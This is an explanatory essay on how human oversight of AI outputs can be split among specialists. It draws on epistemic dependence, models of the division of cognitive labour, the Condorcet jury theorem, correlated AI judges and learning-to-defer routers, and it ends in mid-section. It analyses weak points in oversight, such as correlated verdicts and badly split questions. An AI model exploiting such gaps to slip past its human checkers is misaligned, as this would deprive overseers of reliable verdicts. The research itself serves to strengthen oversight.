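# Dividing the oversight of AI among specialists when no one can judge everything

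## Why can no single person judge everything an AI produces?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system does, check its results, and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, lists ways to step in, such as correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. The European Union's AI Act treats effective oversight as a primary way to reduce risk, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Under the Act, overseers must be able to interpret a system's outputs, reverse or disregard them, and guard against their own tendency to trust a machine too readily.

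People judge an AI system's work at several stages. During training, they rate or label a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model. During evaluation, they check answers for errors so that the developer knows how far to rely on the system. Later, when the system works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with some autonomy, it asks its user for permission before a consequential step, such as sending a payment. The user is then an overseer, which is any person with a role in judging or correcting an AI's work. An oversight question is a question that a human is asked to judge about an AI output, such as whether a dose is safe or a proof is valid. The human's answer is a verdict.

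*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. The supervision can consist of labels, reward signals (scores the model is trained to raise) or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach human level.

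An AI's work can also be too broad for one person to judge, even if there is someone who could judge each part of it. Bowman and colleagues observe that a language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much that is inaccurate or debunked. The same model writes software and runs statistical analyses. No one can study enough to match that breadth. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (Hicks, 2023) estimates that reading all of Wikipedia would take 143 years of full-time work, and Wikipedia is only a brief, nontechnical summary of human knowledge in one language. So people have to divide the judging among themselves, and each has to trust the others on the rest.

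### Relying on other people's word

Epistemic dependence is having to rely on another person's word because one cannot assess the reasons oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that someone without evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. For example, a patient told that an irregular heartbeat is harmless may know that the speaker trained as a cardiologist and carried out an examination. Hardwig points out that such reasons bear on the expert's competence and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who each rely on the next must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. If ten managers sign off an AI's recommendation because a cardiologist approved it, the cardiologist is still the only one who has checked it.

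B can be in an even weaker position, since B has not carried out the inquiry, may lack the talent ever to do so, and cannot weigh A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Hardwig still holds that B's belief is rational. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew. He also rejects the advice to think for oneself. A talented person could stop depending on one expert by learning that expert's subject, but anyone who tried to do this in every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He does allow that a layperson (someone without the specialist knowledge the question requires) may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who lies or covers for colleagues. He also grants that a layperson has no method for deciding what to believe when experts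 disagree.

Experts are in B's position for much of their working lives. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Such dependence has grown since. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that the average number of authors on a scientific paper has risen steadily over the past century, and that one co-author typically cannot replicate another's work. Sometimes a group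 forms only to save time or money, but Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, adds that some projects would be impossible without expertise from several specialties.

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 with a harsher view of trust. On Levy's reading of that paper, laypeople can gain knowledge from experts but cannot really have good reasons for accepting what a given expert tells them, so those who trust the right one are in effect lucky.

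All of this concerns human experts, but it applies easily to the human side of AI oversight. A cardiologist who accepts a statistician's approval of an analysis is in the same position as B. The argument applies less well to the AI itself, because Hardwig's layperson has grounds for thinking that the expert made a proper inquiry, whereas whether the AI did so is one of the things the overseers have to find out.

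This dependence comes from what Elijah Millgram, another philosopher, calls hyperspecialisation: fields have become so narrow, and their training so particular, that outsiders cannot follow the reasoning inside them. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Millgram warns that people will make bad decisions wherever they need to understand more than one discipline at a time. Besides knowing different facts, specialists absorb different standards for what counts as good information and good reasoning. Millgram illustrates this from his own experience in *Are you Serious?* (2018). An argument that a philosopher finds elegant can look circuitous and fragile to a historian, while the philosopher may see only piles of evidence in a case the historian finds decisive. He also remarks that only a programmer can see that a piece of code is clumsy.

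Explanations from specialists may not be enough for outsiders to judge their work. In *Resisting the great endarkenment*, a reply to Millgram's book, Heather Douglas agreed that people are hyperspecialisers, though not that they move from one specialism to another in series, as Millgram had held. She looked to explanation as a remedy where success is hard to see directly. Millgram doubts that explanation can secure quality. He reports that a bright class will keep raising objections to a philosophical argument until the teacher changes the subject, and that it takes long experience to tell fatal objections from irrelevant ones. His evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from philosophy and painting. A programmer can at least run a test in front of a client, but a layperson who hears a fluent account of why a statistical method suits a trial faces the difficulty Millgram describes, because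 knowing which doubts to press is part of a specialist's training.

Fields of expertise are narrower than job titles suggest. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) collects studies in which neurologists diagnosed cardiac cases poorly and in which skill at one surgical procedure did not extend even to closely related ones. Radiologists, who search images for a living, did no better than anyone else at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo* pictures. A specialist is therefore best understood as someone who is much more reliable than most people on questions in one narrow field and a layperson elsewhere.

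### How far apart the fields are

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues measured the gap between experts and skilled outsiders with a test called GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), whose questions were meant to be ones a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two groups then tried to answer them: people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field, and highly skilled people from outside it, who had unrestricted access to the web and used it for over 30 minutes on average.

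The specialists got 65% of the questions right and the outsiders 34%. Blind guessing would yield 25%, so intelligence and a search engine lifted the outsiders about 9 points above chance, while the specialists scored 40 points above it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the specialists' score at 74% after discounting errors they later recognised, which means they still missed about a quarter of the questions. Sending a hard question to the right field makes a correct verdict much more likely, but a substantial chance of error remains.

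As a comparison between humans and AI, GPQA is now history. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (2026), a paper from the same company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that leading models have overtaken experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. By autumn 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* was 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm behind Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer runs the test on new models, because scores have bunched near the top. (Leaderboards often print the 65% and 34% beside the Diamond scores, but those figures belong to the full set. The Diamond questions are by selection ones that the expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders did not.)

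Better models have done nothing to close the gap between one person and another on GPQA. That gap is only a rough guide to oversight, because GPQA measured how well people answer questions, while an overseer judges an answer that an AI has already worked out and defended. That may be easier or harder. GPQA also came with reference answers, which the testers took as correct and scored everyone against, but a new drug trial has no such answers. Finding people who can supply them is getting harder. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that research mathematicians needed months to write a few hundred problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and stresses that the most capable experts are a finite resource.

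An AI assistant can evidently help one person judge more than they could alone, but it may not enable them to judge everything. Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions from many specialised subjects, and separately questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, and let them consult a chat assistant that often made mistakes. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. However, the experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four participants on each, and the participants had no straightforward way to be certain that any particular answer was right. The 2022 assistant also made errors often enough for a careful outsider to catch some of them. The experiment did not show whether outsiders can catch the rarer errors of a model that outscores specialists.

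### A dosing report and its four judges

Suppose an AI system analyses data from a clinical trial of a heart drug and recommends a daily dose in a sixty-page report, with the code attached. A cardiologist can judge whether the side effects listed as minor really are minor for someone with a weak heart. A statistician is needed to judge whether the data support this dose over a lower one, and a programmer is needed to check that the code works as described in the report.

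The report also needs someone to speak for the patients, who may care more about constant tiredness than about a small reduction in risk. This person makes a different kind of contribution from the others. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that non-specialists bear the consequences of choices they did not make and could not have checked, and that they know things about their own stakes that any expert's framing may miss. Hicks goes further and counts lived experience as a source of expertise alongside formal training. His example is ACT UP, the AIDS activist movement, which challenged public health authorities that were fully competent but unresponsive to the people they served.

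Somebody has to split the work into questions before these four people can reach a decision, because "Is this dose right?" is too large for any one of them to answer. A careless split can hide an error from all of them. For example, the code might leave out every patient who missed the final visit. The programmer confirms that the code follows the analysis plan. The statistician says the method is sound if patients missed the visit for reasons unrelated to the drug. The cardiologist knows that the drug can cause fainting at high doses, which would keep people at home, but nobody has asked about missed visits. The recommended dose is then too high, even though each specialist answered their own question correctly.

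Oversight also needs a router, the person, rule or program that decides who judges which question. It could be a hospital manager with a list of names, a policy that sends all code to the software team, or a program that has learned when to defer to a human. The verdicts then have to be combined. If the cardiologist accepts the dose, the statistician finds the evidence thin and the patients' representative would prefer less of the drug, a majority vote makes little sense, because they answered different questions. Somebody also has to oversee how the questions were split, the judges chosen and the verdicts combined, even when an AI did part of this work. That task usually falls to a board, a regulator or the public, who are laypeople in most of the fields involved.

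Choosing a judge is hard because it takes knowledge of the field in question. Hardwig observes that people who cannot assess an expert's reasons also cannot tell whether someone is an expert, and can expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking others often helps, as when a patient asks several doctors about the local cardiologists, but the patient is then relying on the doctors' judgment of the cardiologists as well as on the cardiologist's judgment of the heart. Most disciplines also contain subspecialties whose borders outsiders typically cannot see, as Millgram notes, so a manager may not realise that a question about heart rhythm and one about heart failure could call for different people.

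Experts will not always correct people who ask them about subjects outside their field. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how credentials and past successes give specialists an authority that audiences extend to neighbouring subjects. Courts, policy consultations and the media often want an immediate answer. An expert who admits to being out of their field suffers professionally, while a confident answer wins approval even when it is wrong. A manager who asks a distinguished neurologist about cardiac risk may well get an opinion.

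Hardwig argues that a layperson who ends up with a lesser expert instead of a greater one still gets a better opinion than their own. This holds as long as the lesser expert works in the right field. The neurologists' poor performance on cardiac cases suggests that the advantage can shrink quickly outside the expert's field, and a manager may be unable to tell the two situations apart. Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for the general difficulty a layperson has in telling which apparent expert to trust.

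## Should judges be spread across questions or share the same one?

Suppose a hospital has found three competent statisticians, and the report on the heart drug raises three statistical questions. The router could give each statistician one question (coverage), or assign all three to the most important question and take the majority verdict (redundancy). Coverage leaves each verdict to one fallible person, while redundancy leaves two questions unchecked.

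Philosophers of science have studied a similar choice under the name "division of cognitive labour". They ask how a community of researchers should divide itself among rival approaches to a problem. Several of their best-known results depend on the researchers looking for answers, whereas overseers judge answers that an AI has already produced.

### Backing the less likely approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so every rational chemist uses crystallography. But if only the models can reveal the structure, the community never finds it. A planner would have assigned some chemists to the less promising method. Kitcher's historical examples include Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept defending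 continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent.

The model gives each method a return function (later writers say "success function"), p(n), which is the chance that the method delivers an answer if n people work on it. In one version p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. The first few workers add the most. If at most one of the two methods can succeed, and N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

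n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k = 0.2, and the ceilings are 50% for crystallography and 30% for the models. The formula puts about 11 chemists on crystallography and 9 on the models, and the community succeeds 69.5% of the time. If all 20 use crystallography, it succeeds 49% of the time. The nine chemists working on the models add 25 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with under 5 if they joined the other 11 on crystallography.

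Chemists who each follow the best evidence will not divide themselves this way, so Kitcher's remedy is to rely on their vanity. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of winning is then p(n)/n, which falls as more chemists use the method, so some will switch to the less promising method for selfish reasons. With the numbers above, they settle at 14 and 6, and the community succeeds 68% of the time, almost as often as under the planner. The remedy can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers before it yields much, because a chemist who switches alone then gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once would help.

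Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to a real institution, the rule that the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He explains this priority rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

### Explorers on a landscape

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects in advance, but *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to discover them. Its landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares, each standing for one approach to a research topic. A square's height represents the significance of what the approach would reveal, and the grid is flat except for two hills. Scientists called "controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else, "followers" prefer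 squares that others have visited, and "mavericks" avoid those squares.

Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Groups of ten controls found both in 95% of runs but needed about 6,000 rounds. Groups of ten followers never found both. When ten mavericks joined 400 followers, the share of significant ground the community explored rose from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers and that a mixture of the two is probably best.

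Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) read the simulation's code and replied in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. A "greater than or equal to" sign in place of "greater than" also made isolated followers step back and forth between two squares forever. In the corrected simulation, ten controls always found both peaks, in 107 rounds on average, while ten mavericks found both in only 75% of runs. Followers explored no more ground when mavericks joined them, so the mavericks' own exploring accounted for the whole improvement.

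Alexander and colleagues accept that researchers should work on different things, which they call epistemic coordination, but deny that the simulation gives any reason for researchers to choose their work in different ways. Later versions of the landscape have produced results more favourable to such differences. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) finds that a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) finds a benefit only when the problems are hard enough. A router would need to know the shape of the landscape before applying any of these models.

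### Keeping disagreement alive

Kevin Zollman's models, from 2007 and 2010, are about who hears whose results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with doctors who know that an old drug works half the time but are unsure whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce fresh evidence about it. If everyone talks to everyone, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole community to drop the new drug even though it is better, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor talks to only two others, the community learns more slowly but is more often right.

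According to Zollman's 2010 paper, such a community needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. Either sparse communication or stubborn initial beliefs can provide it. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, an online glossary entry, repeats his warning that combining the two prolongs the disagreement too much and leaves the community worse off than either alone. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a later review, argues that many of the known ways to improve a team's solutions work by prolonging this diversity.

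However, the advantage of talking less depends on the simulation's settings. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1% against 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other values and found that talking less helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the options. When learning is easier, talking less just slows everyone down.

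Hong and Page (2004) make a still bolder claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value, and problem solvers look for the highest. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of ten drawn at random beats a team of the ten with the best individual records. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

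Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She shows that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, because it assumes that no single solver always finds the highest point but that all the solvers together always do. It then compares a group containing every kind of solver with many identical copies of the best one, so it doesn't help anyone decide whom to hire. Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but did not confirm their explanation for it. Teams that she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median randomly chosen team. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot show when.

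### From finding answers to judging them

In most of these models, anyone who succeeds can tell that they have. Kitcher assumes that any answer a method delivers is recognisably correct or incorrect. On Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, a scientist who visits a square always learns its true significance. Hong and Page's solvers can see whether the next point is higher. Only one member of the group therefore needs to succeed, because the others will recognise the success and adopt it.

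Nobody can tell whether an overseer's verdict is right just by seeing it. Suppose three statisticians each have an independent 80% chance of finding the right answer. If anyone can recognise that answer once it is found, the group fails only when all three fail, so it succeeds 99.2% of the time. If nobody can tell which verdict is right and the majority decides, the group is right 89.6% of the time.

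Repetition also matters more in oversight. Weisberg and Muldoon remark that repeating a crucial experiment matters only insofar as it helps establish that the first result was right, but establishing that is an overseer's whole job. Alexander and colleagues add, in a note, that if scientists sometimes misjudge a square and publish the mistake, mavericks, who avoid explored ground, may miss a peak for a very long time. A router that never sends a question to a second judge has the same weakness.

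Kitcher's point about diminishing returns also applies to judging. Extra judges on one question add less and less, so it can be right to send a good judge to a less important question that nobody has looked at. His warning about individual choices probably applies too, since specialists who choose for themselves may all pick the most interesting question. The prize is harder to apply, because someone has to know who won it. Without a reference answer, a manager could reward judges for agreeing with the majority, but this would encourage them to guess what their colleagues will say.

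Zollman's result applies only partly to judges. Early agreement hurts his doctors because they stop gathering evidence, whereas judges of a finished report may have no more evidence to gather. Still, a small panel facing a close question with little data resembles the conditions under which Rosenstock and colleagues found that less communication helps. A simpler reason to keep judges apart at first is that a judge who has heard a colleague's opinion no longer provides an independent check.

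Whether to prefer varied judges or able ones seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research finding that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Ability is therefore probably more important for checking a proof, and diversity for estimating how many patients will stop taking a drug.

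### What extra judges add

The theory that fits judging best is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose that each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority then becomes more accurate as the (odd) number of voters grows, approaching certainty.

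If three judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five such judges is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If three judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, so when a question tends to mislead people, a panel of them is less accurate than any one member.

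The judges also have to be competent on the same question. If a cardiologist who is right about the heart 80% of the time joins a panel with a programmer and a statistician who can only guess, the majority vote is right 65% of the time. Asking the cardiologist alone would be better, unless the panel gives the cardiologist's vote more weight.

Independence is harder to ensure than competence. Three statisticians may have learned from the same textbook or trusted the same faulty summary of the data. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and they decide by majority vote. If they err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If a shared source of error makes all three right or wrong together half the time, the majority is right only 84.8% of the time overall, which halves the improvement from adding two judges.

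Researchers have measured such losses among AI models that judge the work of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an effective number of independent ones:

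effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

On the main set of questions the correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the actual panel was right 72% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

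This problem can be worse with more capable judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, lower than that of the three best models. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict majority accuracy.

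In the invented case, the errors of the three statisticians who share a source of error have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured in leading models. Neither study shows how strongly human specialists' errors correlate. Specialists' shared training gives some reason to expect correlation, and a router could try to reduce it by choosing judges who trained in different places or use different methods.

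### Coverage against redundancy

Suppose that each of the hospital's three statisticians is independently right 80% of the time, that a statistician's verdict replaces the AI's answer, and that the AI's unchecked answers are right half the time. Spreading the statisticians across three questions gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 correct answers on average. Putting them all on one question and taking the majority verdict gives 0.896 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.896. Spreading them does better because the first statistician raises a question's accuracy from 50% to 80%, while the next two together add less than 10 points.

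The result can change when one question matters more. The table counts each correct answer by its importance.

| | One judge per question | All three on one question, independent errors | All three on one question, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions equally important | 2.4 | 1.896 | 1.848 |
| One question ten times as important as each of the others | 9.6 | 9.96 | 9.48 |

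Putting all three statisticians on the main question is better than spreading them out once that question is more than 6.25 times as important as each of the others, provided their errors are independent. If they share errors half the time, the threshold doubles to 12.5. In that case, a router designed for independent errors would put all three on a question that is ten times as important as the others, even though spreading them out would give better results.

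The threshold also depends on the AI's own accuracy. With independent errors, it falls from 6.25 to about 2.1 if the AI's unchecked answers are right 70% of the time. Above roughly 75%, concentrating the judges on one question is better even when all three questions are equally important, because a lone judge who is right 80% of the time can hardly improve on the AI. This is partly because the calculation assumes that the judge's verdict replaces the AI's answer. A real overseer sees the answer and may overrule it only when sure it is wrong, in which case one judge per question remains useful at higher levels of AI accuracy.

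The router doesn't have to assign all three judges at the start. Two judges who vote on a yes-or-no question, with a coin toss to settle ties, are no more accurate than one, but whether they agree is a useful signal. Independent judges who are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the router calls a third judge only when the first two disagree, it gets the same 89.6% accuracy as always using three, with an average of 2.32 judges per question. Accuracy doesn't drop because a third vote can't change a verdict the first two agree on. This check is weaker when judges share errors half the time. The first two judges then agree in 84% of cases but are right in only 86% of those, and the router calls the third judge half as often.

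## How is a question matched to the right judge?

The hospital's three statisticians were equally good, so it didn't matter who took which question. Real judges differ, so the router has to choose a judge for each question. It can estimate each judge's chance of error from past cases, start every question with a cheap judge who passes the hard ones to a stronger judge, or compare the text of the question with what each judge has written.

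### Estimating who is likely to be wrong

Deferral means passing a question from an AI system, or from one judge, to another judge. In "learning to defer", a program learns from past cases when to do this. It estimates how likely each judge is to be wrong about an input x, adds the cost of using that judge, and picks the lowest total:

choose the judge k with the smallest eₖ(x) + cₖ,

where eₖ(x) is judge k's chance of error on x and cₖ is the cost of asking, in the same units as errors. The AI counts as one of the judges.

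Suppose an AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about a drug interaction, a pharmacist 6% and a cardiologist 3%. The AI costs almost nothing to use, but the hospital would accept 4 extra errors per hundred questions to avoid asking the pharmacist, and 10 to avoid asking the cardiologist. Adding these to the expected errors per hundred gives totals of 15 for the AI, 10 for the pharmacist and 13 for the cardiologist, so the question goes to the pharmacist, who has the lowest total. If the AI has only a 3% chance of error on another interaction, its answer stands, because the 4 points added for the pharmacist's time already exceed its total of 3.

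The method grew out of older work on programs that may decline to answer. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras and colleagues took into account that a human then answers and may also be wrong, so their program weighs its own confidence against the human's. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Bary, Macq and Petit point to a flaw in Madras's version. Its loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, was not "consistent", meaning that the program with the best score did not necessarily make the fewest errors together with its human.

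Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag repaired this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The program divides 100% of probability among the ordinary answers and the option to defer. In a simplified form of the loss that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick present in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), training reduces

−log p(true answer) − r × log p(defer),

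where r is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes up the share of the true answer. The second pushes up the share of deferring, but only on cases the expert got right. Suppose that on some type of input the AI's best answer is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to those chances, which gives 0.7/1.8 = 39% to the answer and 0.8/1.8 = 44% to deferring, so the program defers.

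Later work added more experts. According to Bary and colleagues, an early method for training an AI together with a whole team was again inconsistent, and Rajeev Verma and colleagues developed a consistent loss in 2023. That same year, Anqi Mao and colleagues developed a way to train the AI first and the router afterwards.

Training such a router normally requires every expert's answer to every training example, which is expensive when the experts are cardiologists. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that consults at most one expert per example. The algorithm keeps a pool of routing rules that still fit the evidence. For each example, it picks an expert at random, and it is more likely to query that expert when the remaining rules disagree more about them. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert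 queries.

Bary and colleagues use a router that needs no training. It applies conformal prediction to an existing AI model, replacing the model's single answer with a set of plausible ones. The router runs the model on about 1,000 cases with known answers and records how poorly the model rated the true answer in each. It uses these scores to set a cutoff for including answers, so that the set for a new case will contain the true answer with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains one answer, the router accepts it. If it contains several, the router picks the expert with the best record on past cases where both the expert's answer and the true answer were in that set. For example, a skin lesion that could be either a melanoma or a harmless mole goes to the dermatologist who is best at telling those two apart, even if a colleague is better across all lesions.

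On everyday images labelled by real volunteers, this method was right 99.2% to 99.5% of the time, compared with about 99.6% for the best trained router. It needed 1,500 answers from each expert instead of 50,000, and it sent half to two-thirds of the images to people, while the trained routers sent all or nearly all of them. On skin lesions it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the best expert alone and 81% to 84% for the models alone. However, Bary and colleagues simulated the nine experts in that test, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases in a category, so it would not detect that a dermatologist recognises melanomas well on pale skin but poorly on dark skin.

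All of these systems choose from a fixed list of answers and learn from cases with reference answers. "Is this dose safe?" can be answered yes or no, but a hospital may have few past doses that anyone has established were safe or unsafe.

### When the best judge has no time left

So far the router could send any number of questions to the same person. Suppose instead that two judges can each take only one question, and that their chances of error are as follows.

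| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5% | 10% |
| Judge B | 10% | 40% |

Suppose judges A and B can each take one question. A's error rate is 5% on question 1 and 10% on question 2, while B's is 10% and 40%. A router that deals with one question at a time gives question 1 to A and then has only B left for question 2, so the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. Swapping the judges reduces it to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The best assignment depends on how much better A is than B on each question, which is 5 percentage points on question 1 and 30 on question 2.

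Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule under such limits is to give each judge a "shadow price", a number that reflects how scarce the judge's time is, and send each question to the judge with the lowest sum of error probability and price. In the example, any price on A's time between 0.05 and 0.30 gives the better assignment. At 0.10, A's totals are 0.15 and 0.20, so question 1 goes to B and question 2 goes to A. The router can make this assignment without advance notice of question 2, as long as the price is about right.

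Wu and colleagues find the price by starting with a guess and adjusting it. A judge's price rises with each question they receive and falls a little whenever another judge gets one. In one test, two programs trained on medical images from different hospitals divided the images from a third hospital. With an equal split, the combined error rate was about 23%. A router with no limits, which had learned each program's strengths in advance from the test images themselves, reduced it to 16%, so much of the remaining error came from having to learn those strengths while assigning questions. Across all the datasets, the method did better than assigning questions at random within the same limits, though random assignment is a weak baseline. Most of the judges were AI models, but one of the main tests paired a neural network with a human annotator, and the result was similar.

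Judges can fall behind on a busy afternoon even if they stay within a yearly limit on their workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model an AI that can pass questions to a pool of experts with a queue. Their main simulations assign a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If the experts answered immediately, the best policy would be to defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds, which lowers the cutoff to 69% at most, and it falls further as the queue grows. A hospital that followed this rule would accept AI answers with a lower chance of being right on busy days. The AI answers came from real language models working on mathematics and medical exam questions, while the experts were simulated and never wrong.

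Real experts also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that counts how many cases the expert has handled. It plans a session of 100 or 200 images at once, so it can avoid tiring the expert with easy images. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of the work went to the human. Zhang and colleagues simulated all of the experts, whose accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then fell along a curve taken from psychology and never recovered within a session.

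Mou and colleagues built a router that keeps a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, without assuming that the expert's accuracy follows a particular curve. They tested it on everyday images with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Combined accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a router that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, but with only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern.

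Mou and colleagues also ran a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a published study of fatigue over a working week. They exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. Because this radiologist was simulated, the only evidence that such routers help when the judges are real people comes from three annotators who sorted small pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

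### Passing the hard questions up

Estimating everyone's chance of error on every question is a lot of work. Many organisations use a simpler method, in which a junior person tries first and asks for help when stuck. Luis Garicano explained why in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), an economic model of the firm. Because some problems are more common than others, workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who passes anything still unsolved to someone with rarer knowledge.

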